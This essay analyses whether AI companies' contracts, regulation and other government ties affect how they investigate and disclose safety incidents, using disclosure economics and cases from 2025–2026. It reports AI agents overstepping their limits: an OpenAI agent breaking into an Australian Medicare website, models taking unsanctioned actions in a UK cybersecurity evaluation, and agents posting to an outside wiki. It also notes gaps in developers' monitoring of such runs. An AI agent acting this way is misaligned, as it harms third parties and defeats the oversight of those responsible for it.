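# Whether AI Companies' Ties to Governments Shape How They Respond to Safety Incidents

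## How are AI companies tied to governments?

A government tie is anything of value that an AI company gets or hopes to get from a government, or fears the government will take away, such as a contract, a building permit, legal protection or a favourable rule. The leading American developers all have several such ties. A safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, nearly causes harm, or escapes its developer's limits, including through misuse by outsiders. The companies largely decide for themselves how to respond to these incidents. The question is whether their government ties change what they investigate, whom they tell and what they publish.

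A case from Australia shows why someone might ask whether government ties affect how AI companies respond to safety incidents. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) broke into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The public learned of the breach on 23 September from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", as ABC News reported in *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had spent the time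 checking the facts.

OpenAI had other business with the Australian government, the victim of the breach. It had won two one-year contracts, one for $50,000 with the Treasury and one for $25,000 with the Commonwealth Grants Commission. It had also hired a lobbyist in Canberra and sent executives to discuss data centres, according to Startup Daily's *OpenAI just won a 2nd Australian government contract* (2025). In September 2026, the month of the email, OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, each urged a parliamentary inquiry to reconsider Australia's ban on training AI on the country's creative work, according to Reuters's *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026). Once the breach was public, the government was expected to make companies report rogue agents, and it intended to bring criminal charges if it could, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI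 apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). OpenAI's small sales, its large request and a possible prosecution therefore all depended on the same government. The dates don't show that OpenAI waited for any of these reasons, since a company with no Australian business might also take a month to check the facts.

### Customer, regulator, protector, punisher

Governments buy AI, and the best-documented purchases are American. In July 2025, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, under which the department may spend up to $200 million with each company (CDAO, 2025). *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) reports that the agreements run for two years.

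The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the outlet obtained by suing the Pentagon. Under the contracts, the Pentagon may brief AI companies on military missions and threats, while the companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and forecast the dangers that their next models might bring. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told the outlet that companies reporting the risks of their own products have a conflict of interest. Each company could also use this channel to warn the Pentagon about a danger without telling anyone else, including the rest of the government. Much of the paperwork is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell how the companies have used the channel.

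The department has since reached further agreements with leading AI companies for classified work, leaving out Anthropic after a dispute over contract terms (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*). Civilian agencies also buy AI, but on a smaller scale. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, put the Defense Department's share of federal AI contracts at 70 to 90 per cent. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, announced a 27-month agreement with OpenAI for civilian agencies, due to start on 1 October 2026. It offers a 50 per cent discount and does not require agencies to spend anything. GSA's AI agreements have made such tools available to roughly 3.5 million federal employees. Governments can therefore come to depend on AI companies too, and Vaintrob warned that a government relying heavily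 on AI may find it harder to oversee the companies that supply it.

As regulators, governments test models and set reporting rules, and testing is the lighter of the two roles. In 2025 OpenAI worked with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff looked for weaknesses in its products and retested them after repairs, according to the summary *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A government that tests models can learn of an incident before the developer does. OpenAI disclosed that the British institute told it on 3 August 2026 that models from OpenAI and another company had gone beyond the permitted scope of a cybersecurity evaluation begun on 25 July. Because the institute already knew, OpenAI did not have to decide whether to inform it.

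Reporting rules place heavier demands on AI companies than their other ties to governments do. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They also agree to send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, described these terms in a late 2025 comparison. It also noted that Chinese rules from 2023 require developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba to report unlawful AI-generated content and misuse by users to the authorities. Those rules mostly concern what a model may publish, rather than incidents such as a model escaping a test environment.

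The value of government protection is harder to measure. Advanced models need specialised chips in very large data centres. The US government controls which foreign buyers may import the most advanced American chips, and public authorities decide whether a developer may build a data centre and how soon it can draw power. Anthropic's papers for its planned stock market listing record $895.4 billion of commitments for computing capacity, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Government decisions on chips, land and electricity affect whether suppliers can deliver the capacity Anthropic has ordered. Some projects abroad also need diplomatic help. OpenAI coordinated its 2025 plan for a data centre in the United Arab Emirates with the US government, according to a list of the company's partnerships in an Australian Department of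 Finance briefing.

Governments can also give AI developers legal protection, which is worth a great deal to them but isn't priced in a contract. California, New York and Illinois have laws that require developers of the most capable models to report certain grave incidents, and Congress can override these laws. A legislature can also limit what injured people may recover in court or, as the two companies asked Australia to do, permit training on copyrighted work.

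Finally, governments can punish AI companies. In 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which can shut it out of defence work. Anthropic has challenged the finding in court. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors the conflict could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. A penalty from one department can therefore affect sales to private companies. It may also influence other developers. After a separate government order against Anthropic in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum suggested in Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions of dollars in revenue to a similar order. That figure is his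 guess at what OpenAI might fear, and OpenAI has not endorsed it.

### How much of the stake is contract money?

Anthropic's listing papers make it possible to compare its Pentagon agreement with its revenue, and the agreement was small by comparison. It had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, an average of $25 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Had Anthropic kept the agreement and earned the full amount, the quarterly average would have been about 0.15 per cent of that quarter's revenue.

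The share would have been larger in July 2025, when Anthropic was a much smaller business, and it excludes all other public contracts. According to Sacra, a firm that compiles data on private companies, no single customer supplied more than 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. This is a looser bound, and it may still miss some public money because agencies can buy through cloud companies and other resellers. A young company with the same contract but few private customers would depend on it far more.

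A company may also hope to earn more from a government than it does now. Australia budgeted $225.2 million over four years for AI in its public service, according to the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026). That is about 3,000 times the combined value of OpenAI's two Australian contracts, although the money goes to government agencies and only part of it could reach any developer. Before the current discount, OpenAI offered ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, TechRound reported. At that price, the company plainly wanted something other than the fee, perhaps later sales or goodwill.

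A company of Anthropic's size therefore has more at stake in government protection and in avoiding punishment than in government contracts. Its commitments for computing capacity are more than 4,000 times the ceiling on its Pentagon contract. The two sums measure different things, and a permit dispute would put only some of the commitments at risk, but a delay to even 1% of them would involve about $9 billion. Contract registers therefore leave out most of what a government can give or withhold.

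### What a company decides after an incident

Disclosure involves several decisions, and the first is how hard to look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through a retrospective review that it said covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A company that never runs such a review has nothing to disclose, so a deadline for reporting known incidents would not apply to it.

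Next, the company chooses whom to tell. It can inform the victim, a government or the public without informing the others. In the Medicare case, the victim was a government, which then controlled when the public heard. Information Age found that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Delaying public disclosure can therefore suit both the company and the government.

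Outside the European code, the big American developers had promised little about when they would report incidents. The Future of Life Institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level, and Google DeepMind said it would aim to share information when a model posed a serious and unmitigated risk to the public. Both promises concern what a model can do, so a company could keep them without reporting any incidents. In September 2026, after press reports of another episode involving its agents, OpenAI acknowledged that it was "past time" to define when and how companies share such incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI also said it was working with dozens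 of regulatory agencies on the matter, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

The company also has to explain what went wrong, and it can blame the model, its own staff, an outside tester or the victim's weak security. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models under outside evaluation tried to hack third parties in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson stressed that one such test had used "reduced safeguards", and a person familiar with the matter cited ambiguity between the companies about procedures. Both accounts may well be accurate, but they place the fault in the test conditions, which a company can fix without changing the model.

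Finally, the company decides what to change. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force, with credits from a $1 billion fund to pay for work with the government. A remedy like this may improve security, but it also creates a new tie between the company and the government.

Government ties could influence all these choices, because the people who manage relations with governments help make them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its incident response coordinates research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy teams. Any large company would probably do the same, and a policy team's involvement is weak evidence that it influences decisions. But its involvement does mean that a pending contract or permit can come up without anyone breaking a rule.

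### Four claims about the effect

The thesis under test is that ties silence companies, so that a developer with more to gain or lose from a government investigates less, tells fewer people and tells them later. Three rival claims compete with it:

- Ties lead companies to advertise the dangers that suit them, such as attacks by a foreign adversary, while they say little about their own failures.
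- Ties make companies more open, because customers and regulators demand information and can punish a company that hides it.
- Ties matter little beside commercial pressure, legal risk and the plain difficulty of working out what a model did.

These claims predict different patterns. If the thesis is right, companies with similar incidents should differ in openness according to what each has at stake with governments. If companies advertise selectively, they should publish long, prompt reports on hostile users and short, late ones on containment failures, in which a model reaches systems it was meant to be kept from. If ties encourage openness, a government that buys or tests a company's models should hear about incidents sooner than one that does neither. If ties matter little, delays should depend on lawsuits, worried customers and the length of the investigation, whichever government is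 involved. Different claims can also hold for different audiences, since a company may brief an agency within days while the public finds out months later.

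## Why might a government tie make a company say less?

A company that finds a safety incident in its own records can disclose it or keep quiet, and either choice may cost money. Disclosure can bring lawsuits, lost customers and bad press. Keeping quiet costs nothing if the incident stays hidden, but if it comes out, the company faces the same losses plus a further cost for having hidden it. Simple arithmetic shows how a government tie changes these costs.

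### The decision as a sum

Let D be the company's loss from disclosing an incident, p the chance that a hidden incident comes out anyway, and F the extra loss if someone catches the company hiding it. Staying silent loses the company p(D + F) on average, so it does better to disclose when D is smaller than that.

Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a company $20 million. If the company hides the incident, there is a 40 per cent chance that it comes out anyway, which would cost the company the same $20 million plus another $40 million for being caught. The expected cost of silence is therefore 0.4 × (20 + 40), or $24 million. That is more than the cost of disclosure, so the company discloses.

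Now suppose the company also has a government relationship worth $200 million, and disclosure makes that relationship 10 percentage points less likely to survive. The expected loss of $20 million raises D to $40 million. The cost of silence rises by only $8 million, to $32 million, because a company that stays silent loses government goodwill only if the incident comes out. Silence is now cheaper than disclosure, so the company keeps quiet about an incident it would otherwise have disclosed.

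Finally, suppose the government also punishes concealment. If it discovers that the company hid the incident, the relationship becomes another 15 percentage points less likely to survive. F rises by 30, to 70, and silence costs 44, so the company discloses after all.

| Situation | D | F | Cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No government tie | 20 | 40 | 24 | Disclose |
| Government punishes the incident | 40 | 40 | 32 | Stay silent |
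| Government punishes the incident and the hiding | 40 | 70 | 44 | Disclose |

The same relationship can therefore make a company quieter or more open, depending on whether the government punishes the incident or the hiding, and how heavily. In the example, silence costs $4 million more than disclosure in both the first case and the last, because the 15-point penalty for hiding exactly cancels the effect of the 10-point penalty for the incident. The two cancel whenever the penalty for hiding is (1 − p)/p times the penalty for the incident, where p is the chance of exposure. With a 40 per cent chance of exposure, that ratio is 1.5. With a 10 per cent chance it is 9, so a government that takes away 10 points for an incident would have to take away the other 90 for hiding it. If incidents rarely come out, penalties for hiding them can hardly offset penalties for the incidents themselves.

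The values of D, p and F also differ between audiences. For the same incident, p may be close to 1 for a government agency that tests models and close to 0 for the public, so the company may do best to tell the agency and say nothing in public. Jorgensen, Li and Melumad (2022) observed in *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness* that economic research on disclosure had neglected the question of whom a firm tells.

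### When silence counts as bad news

A classic result in economics implies that keeping quiet shouldn't work. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six. Buyers assume the worst that fits the seller's words, so the seller does best to tell them everything.

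Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called games of persuasion, in which an interested party chooses what evidence to show a decision-maker. One of his examples was a firm facing its regulator. Among AI developers, one with no incidents would say so. A developer with one minor incident would then report it, to avoid being mistaken for a company with something worse, and so on until only the developer with the worst record was silent, and its silence would reveal that record. A government that reasoned like this would treat a silent supplier as a dangerous one, so the supplier would have no reason to stay silent.

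The result depends on strict conditions. Grossman's buyers know that the seller knows the number of apples, and they can check it afterwards for free. Milgrom assumed that communication costs nothing and that the decision-maker can detect when someone withholds information.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold news. In the better-known one, investors can't tell whether a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and look like one who has none.

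A company can hide a bad safety record more easily when outsiders don't know whether it has checked that record. Suppose records are spread evenly from 0 (terrible) to 100 (spotless), and outsiders think there is an even chance that a company has checked its own. A silent company may be hiding a bad record, or it may not have checked, in which case its record is 50 on average. Outsiders who weigh these possibilities correctly give a silent company a score of about 41, so a company that has checked and found a lower score does better to say nothing. If outsiders become 90 per cent sure that the company has checked, the cut-off falls to 24. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* proves the related result that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to learn whether a firm has received information.

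Dye's 1985 theories concern news whose disclosure doesn't change a firm's future earnings. Disclosing an incident does change them if it endangers a contract, so a company with government business has a second reason to keep quiet. Disclosure would cost it money even if everyone interpreted its silence correctly.

AI testing fits Dye's conditions much better than Grossman's, because developers often don't know what their own models have done. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) compares the incidents that developers and testers had made public by the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's monitors had covered only 20 per cent of samples in the training runs behind two reported cases. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of four incidents. OpenAI has said that its review of old activity logs will take months. A developer that reports no incidents may therefore have had none, may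 not have checked its logs, or may be withholding what it found, and it controls the records that would show which.

The "wiki incident" of September 2026 is an example. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. The day before, outside researchers had published a report after finding roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. Until then, OpenAI had looked no different from a company with nothing to disclose.

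### Who decides the penalty for hiding?

In the last case of the worked example, the company discloses only because the government is willing to punish concealment. The economist George Stigler (1971) gave reason to doubt that governments will be so strict. He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. A government's powers to forbid, compel, tax and subsidise are very valuable to any business that can influence their use. ProMarket (2021) explains why producers tend to have more influence than consumers. Producers are few and well informed, each has a lot at stake, and they can reward politicians with campaign money or later jobs, while consumers are many and unorganised, and each loses too little to bother fighting.

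This became known as the theory of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to govern. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make capture more likely: fast technical change, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. AI meets all three. Officials who don't understand a model have to ask its developer, which has an interest in the answer.

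A captured government would lower F by going easy on companies that hide incidents, or lower p by inspecting them less. Either change would give companies less reason to disclose incidents.

But Stigler's "as a rule" was too strong. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) concludes that his account is true of some regulation but not all. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a less absolute version by Sam Peltzman, who developed the theory further. Peltzman accepted that a rule, such as a drug testing requirement, may improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms, which can bear its costs more easily than small ones. A large AI developer might welcome strict incident reporting for the same reason, and capture would then lead to more disclosure.

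Capture theory also treats an industry as one group with one interest, but AI developers compete for the same contracts. A US government wholly under the industry's control probably would not have designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, although Anthropic's rivals may have gained from the designation. Evidence of capture would have to be more specific, such as an agency narrowing reporting duties after companies comment on the drafts. Severe punishment of a favoured supplier for hiding an incident would be evidence against capture.

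### Officials who share the embarrassment

The sum applies to a company that knows what happened, is free to talk about it and deals with a government that wants to know. Each of these assumptions can fail, and the last fails when disclosure would also make officials look bad. They may have bought the model, approved it or left a website open to attack. US aviation regulators were in this position after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which they had certified. Such officials have little reason to punish a company for keeping quiet and may even be grateful, in which case the government's contribution to F is zero or negative. Australian officials' worry that OpenAI might announce the Medicare breach before they were ready is some evidence that officials can prefer a company to stay quiet, although they may only have wanted time to prepare.

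The best evidence against this route is how the UK AI Security Institute handled its July 2026 evaluation, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had reason to be embarrassed, since it had set up the tests itself, but it published a report on 4 August, a week after they ended. The report gave both the total number of runs and the number that went wrong. Lemieux and Abouzeid single it out because a state body wrote it and readers could calculate how often runs went wrong.

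However, the institute's job is to find faults in models, so a candid report also showed that it could do that job. A ministry that relied on a model to run a public service would have more to lose. If such ministries also published their suppliers' failures promptly, the argument that shared embarrassment keeps incidents quiet would be very weak.

### Secrecy terms

A company may also have promised not to talk. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to create a voluntary system for reviewing the most capable models before release. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that participating developers can give government evaluators access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order requires confidentiality and nondisclosure protections for submitted models.

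Nobody outside the arrangement knows the exact terms. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House told companies about the finished framework but had no plans to publish it. The order also lets the government classify the tests that determine which models need review and leaves the final decision to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The companies therefore helped shape secrecy terms that may bind them.

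These terms could lead a company to disclose more or less. Confidentiality protects a developer's designs from leaks, and a developer that trusts the reviewers may show them more, including its failures. But if the terms also cover what the reviewers find, a company could face a penalty for publishing an incident from a review, which raises D. Fewer people would also know about the incident, which lowers p. A Semafor columnist criticised the secrecy but thought there was little to hide yet, because the government was only beginning to learn how to evaluate models.

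The text of the framework would largely settle the question. Most of the worry would go away if the framework made an explicit exception for safety incidents, or if a company reported a failure found during a review and wasn't penalized.

### Staff who anticipate displeasure

Employees may say less about an incident because they guess that officials want them to, even if no official has asked. An engineer may choose a milder word, a manager may leave out a paragraph, and a communications team may delay a statement until after a contract meeting. Each change is small, and the people making it may not think of it as concealment.

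Michael Gregory, a philosopher at Clemson University, describes a similar process in the Miami Herald's *From oversight to coercion* (2026). He argues that the Trump administration's 2025 order against "woke AI" made some ethical safeguards a political liability, without changing what companies could do with their products. In his account, companies then adjusted through many small compromises, without acting in bad faith. His article is an opinion piece about safeguards, and he doesn't show that any company withheld information about an incident. But a company that cuts back its safeguards to suit a government could also come to say less in its incident reports through similar small compromises.

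Staff may also overestimate how much disclosure would endanger the relationship. In the last case of the worked example, the company discloses because the government punishes hiding. If staff believe that disclosure would make the relationship 20 points less likely to survive, when the true figure is 10, they put D at 60 and the cost of silence at 52. They then keep quiet, even though the government has set penalties high enough that an accurate estimate would favour disclosure. Staff had reason to think about contracts in the summer of 2026. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep federal contracts flowing while the White House worked with firms on secret safety measures.

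On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models may have gone after government websites, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*. A nervous supplier might have hidden this, so the disclosure is evidence against the simple view that companies never tell governments unwelcome things. However, Australia's prime minister had made the Medicare breach public two days earlier, which made similar cases much more likely to come out, and a higher risk of exposure favours disclosure however frightened the staff are. A voluntary report on a failure that no outsider was close to finding, published while a large contract was pending, would be stronger evidence that fear of upsetting a government customer doesn't make companies say less. Internal drafts would be better still, since they would show whether the policy team softens incident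 reports.

### Looking less hard

A company loses least from an incident that it never finds. Suppose a model has caused an incident and the company doesn't check its logs. With the same 40 per cent chance that an outsider discovers the incident, the company's expected loss is 0.4 × D. It doesn't pay F, because it hid nothing. Without a government tie, not looking costs an expected $8 million and disclosure costs $20 million. With the tie, these costs rise to $16 million and $40 million, so the saving from not looking doubles from $12 million to $24 million. Punishing concealment doesn't reduce this saving.

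Stricter enforcement of disclosure rules may even make the problem worse. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) models a firm that decides whether to investigate its product and then whether to disclose what it finds. In the model, stricter enforcement makes the firm less likely to report selectively, but also less likely to investigate. The paper concludes that the best policy may have to tolerate some selective reporting so that firms keep investigating.

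This calculation leaves out the benefits of looking for faults, which can be large. A developer that finds a fault early can repair it before it does more damage, and a government might punish negligence as well as concealment. The review in which OpenAI found the Medicare breach is a clear counterexample, since the company carried it out while seeking government business in several countries.

Lawsuits also discourage companies from investigating harms, whether or not they deal with governments. Sean McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that companies avoid documenting harms because people who sue them can obtain the documents. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, and hoped that companies would contribute to it, but after eight years the shared system he wanted has not materialised. He notes that many companies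 instead collect bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the same problem in cyber insurance, where lawyers have suppressed the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

A thin incident record by itself is therefore weak evidence about the effect of government ties. To separate that effect from the effect of lawsuit risk, researchers would need to know what share of its runs each company monitors and how that share changes when the company gains or loses government business. If companies with large government ties monitored at least as much as similar companies without them, the explanation that ties reduce monitoring would fail. If monitoring fell after a contract award while the risk of lawsuits stayed the same, the tie would be the more likely cause.

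## Why do companies publicise some misuse and not other misuse?

In the worked example, disclosing an incident always cost the company money, but some incidents are worth money to the company that reports them. A developer that catches foreign spies using its model can show officials that it is vigilant and show customers how capable the model is. Suppose such a report costs $20 million in business from worried customers but makes a $200 million government relationship 15 percentage points more likely to survive. The expected gain is $30 million, which exceeds the $20 million loss, so the company has a financial reason to publish even if nobody would otherwise have found out.

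Critics accuse AI companies of publicising dangers for political ends. The best-known target of this accusation is a report that Anthropic published in November 2025.

### The espionage report

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to break into computer systems. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

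Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic closed the accounts, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. The public learned of the attack roughly two months after detection. In the Medicare case, the victim heard after 29 days and the public after six weeks. Anthropic's report is therefore weak evidence that companies rush to publicise attacks by foreign adversaries, although the victims did hear sooner than in the Medicare case.

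Security specialists complained that the report gave defenders little they could use. Companies that track hackers usually publish technical traces of an attack, such as internet addresses or file signatures, so that others can search their own networks for them. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a consultant who found no such traces in the report and called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Another specialist, who writes as djnn, objected that readers could verify very little of it. Anthropic also blamed the Chinese state without explaining how it had reached that conclusion. In a report on suspected Chinese hackers a month earlier, the security firm Volexity had included both technical traces and its reasons for thinking that the hackers used AI.

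Other specialists doubted that the campaign mattered much. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, who wanted to see logs and asked why the attackers got so much more out of the model than ordinary users do. Bob Rudis of GreyNoise Intelligence, another security firm, remarked that hype is good for business. He accepted that such tools speed up a tiny fraction of attackers and probably lower their labour costs, but he didn't think they changed the threat meaningfully.

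Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told US senator Chris Murphy, who had commented on the report, that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture." LeCun accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. Meta had released such models, which anyone can download, so it also had a stake in the argument.

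David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had made a similar charge in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulation, after Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, described AI as a "real and mysterious creature". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a public statement that month. He argued that the California safety law Anthropic had supported was not meant to harm start-ups, because it exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

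Anthropic had not replied to LeCun when IBTimes UK published its article, but the company stood by the report and said it had evidence it had not yet released. According to the report, Anthropic had notified industry partners and shared information with affected organisations, so it may have passed on technical details in private, which would partly answer the complaint about indicators. Not every specialist was dismissive, and a threat researcher at Huntress Labs known as Russian Panda said it was interesting to see attackers automate "the boring stuff" in this way.

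The report gives little support to LeCun's charge. Anthropic asked for better detection, stronger safeguards and more sharing of threat information within the industry. It did not ask for a new law or mention open-source models. It also admitted that Claude had often exaggerated its findings during the attacks and had sometimes invented data, which a company wouldn't volunteer if it only wanted to frighten people. A commercial motive is easier to find, since Anthropic recommended that security teams use AI for defence and sells AI for that purpose. Politicians could still use the report to argue for regulation, whatever Anthropic intended.

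### Accusations of copying

Three months later, Anthropic did connect a misuse report to a policy it wanted. On 23 February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Fortune placed the accusation within a long-running debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins (Lichtenberg, 2026).

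According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 150,000, or roughly 1 per cent, although Anthropic listed it first.

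The most obvious harm was to Anthropic's business, because copying lets a competitor catch up cheaply. Anthropic said the copying also endangered national security, because copied models would probably lack the originals' safeguards and foreign governments could use them for surveillance or hacking. It also argued that the episode strengthened the case for US export controls on advanced chips. Some people had taken Chinese developers' rapid progress as proof that the controls were failing. Anthropic replied that this progress depended in significant part on copying American models, and that copying on such a scale itself requires advanced chips.

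Export controls favour Anthropic by limiting the chips available to its Chinese competitors, and the company has consistently supported them. It also used its disclosure to argue for keeping them. That gives readers a reason to check the evidence carefully, but it doesn't make the accusation false. Anthropic gave more grounds for blaming these companies than it had given in November. It cited network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It also said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities.

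### Which countries appear in OpenAI's reports?

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024, and had described more than 40 networks by October 2025. The table below uses six of these reports to give a rough count of whom the company exposes. Two, both titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, came out in June and October 2025, and the other four came out between February and October 2026. The table sorts all their cases by the country where OpenAI thought the operators were probably based, or by the operators' language where it named only that.

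| Report | Cases | China | Russia | Iran | Cambodia | Other or unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| October 2025 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| February 2026 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| June 2026 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| August 2026 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| October 2026 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The count for June 2025 relies partly on Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors*, which lists the operations by country. The Cambodian case in October 2025 is a chapter on scams that also covers networks in Myanmar and Nigeria, as the security company Anvilogic notes in its summary. The last column includes a network in the Philippines, a fake employment scheme, a group of Korean-speaking hackers, and two influence operations, Trolling Stone and No Bell, which the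 count does not assign to a country.

China, Russia and Iran account for at least 20 of the 29 cases, or 69 per cent. All three are adversaries of the US government, which is OpenAI's customer and regulator. Cambodia's four cases are all scams, and exposing them brings OpenAI no obvious political advantage.

Allied countries appear as places where private operators work. The Philippines is a US ally, and the network there posted political comments on Facebook and TikTok. In May 2024, OpenAI reported banning accounts run by STOIC, a political campaigning firm in Israel. Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI: Cyber actors exploiting ChatGPT to influence elections* describes accounts in Rwanda, a country friendly with Washington, that OpenAI banned in July 2024 for posting about an election. Apart from Trolling Stone and No Bell, none of the 29 cases identifies the government of a US ally as the operator,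 and none identifies a US agency. Anthropic's two reports are narrower still, since Anthropic accused only a Chinese hacking group and three Chinese companies.

OpenAI also describes its work in political terms. Its October 2025 threat report begins by citing a lobbying document, the company's submission to the White House on AI policy. In the report, OpenAI also promises to build "democratic AI" and keep authoritarian regimes from using AI to gain power.

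The strongest grounds for suspicion come from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), which describes two groups of accounts, both probably Chinese. One produced comments and cartoons blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other criticised US tariffs and technology policy. Most posts drew little or no response, so OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation spreads, but it still published a full report.

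OpenAI needs permits and power for its data centres, and many Americans oppose such centres for reasons unrelated to China. A report that links this opposition to Chinese propaganda could help the company in local disputes. OpenAI acknowledged that the operators were exploiting "existing public concerns", and it didn't accuse ordinary opponents of working for China. It defended publication by saying that the two campaigns revealed what foreign operators were trying to do. This argument is reasonable, but it would apply equally to other failed campaigns, and OpenAI chose two that concerned its own industry.

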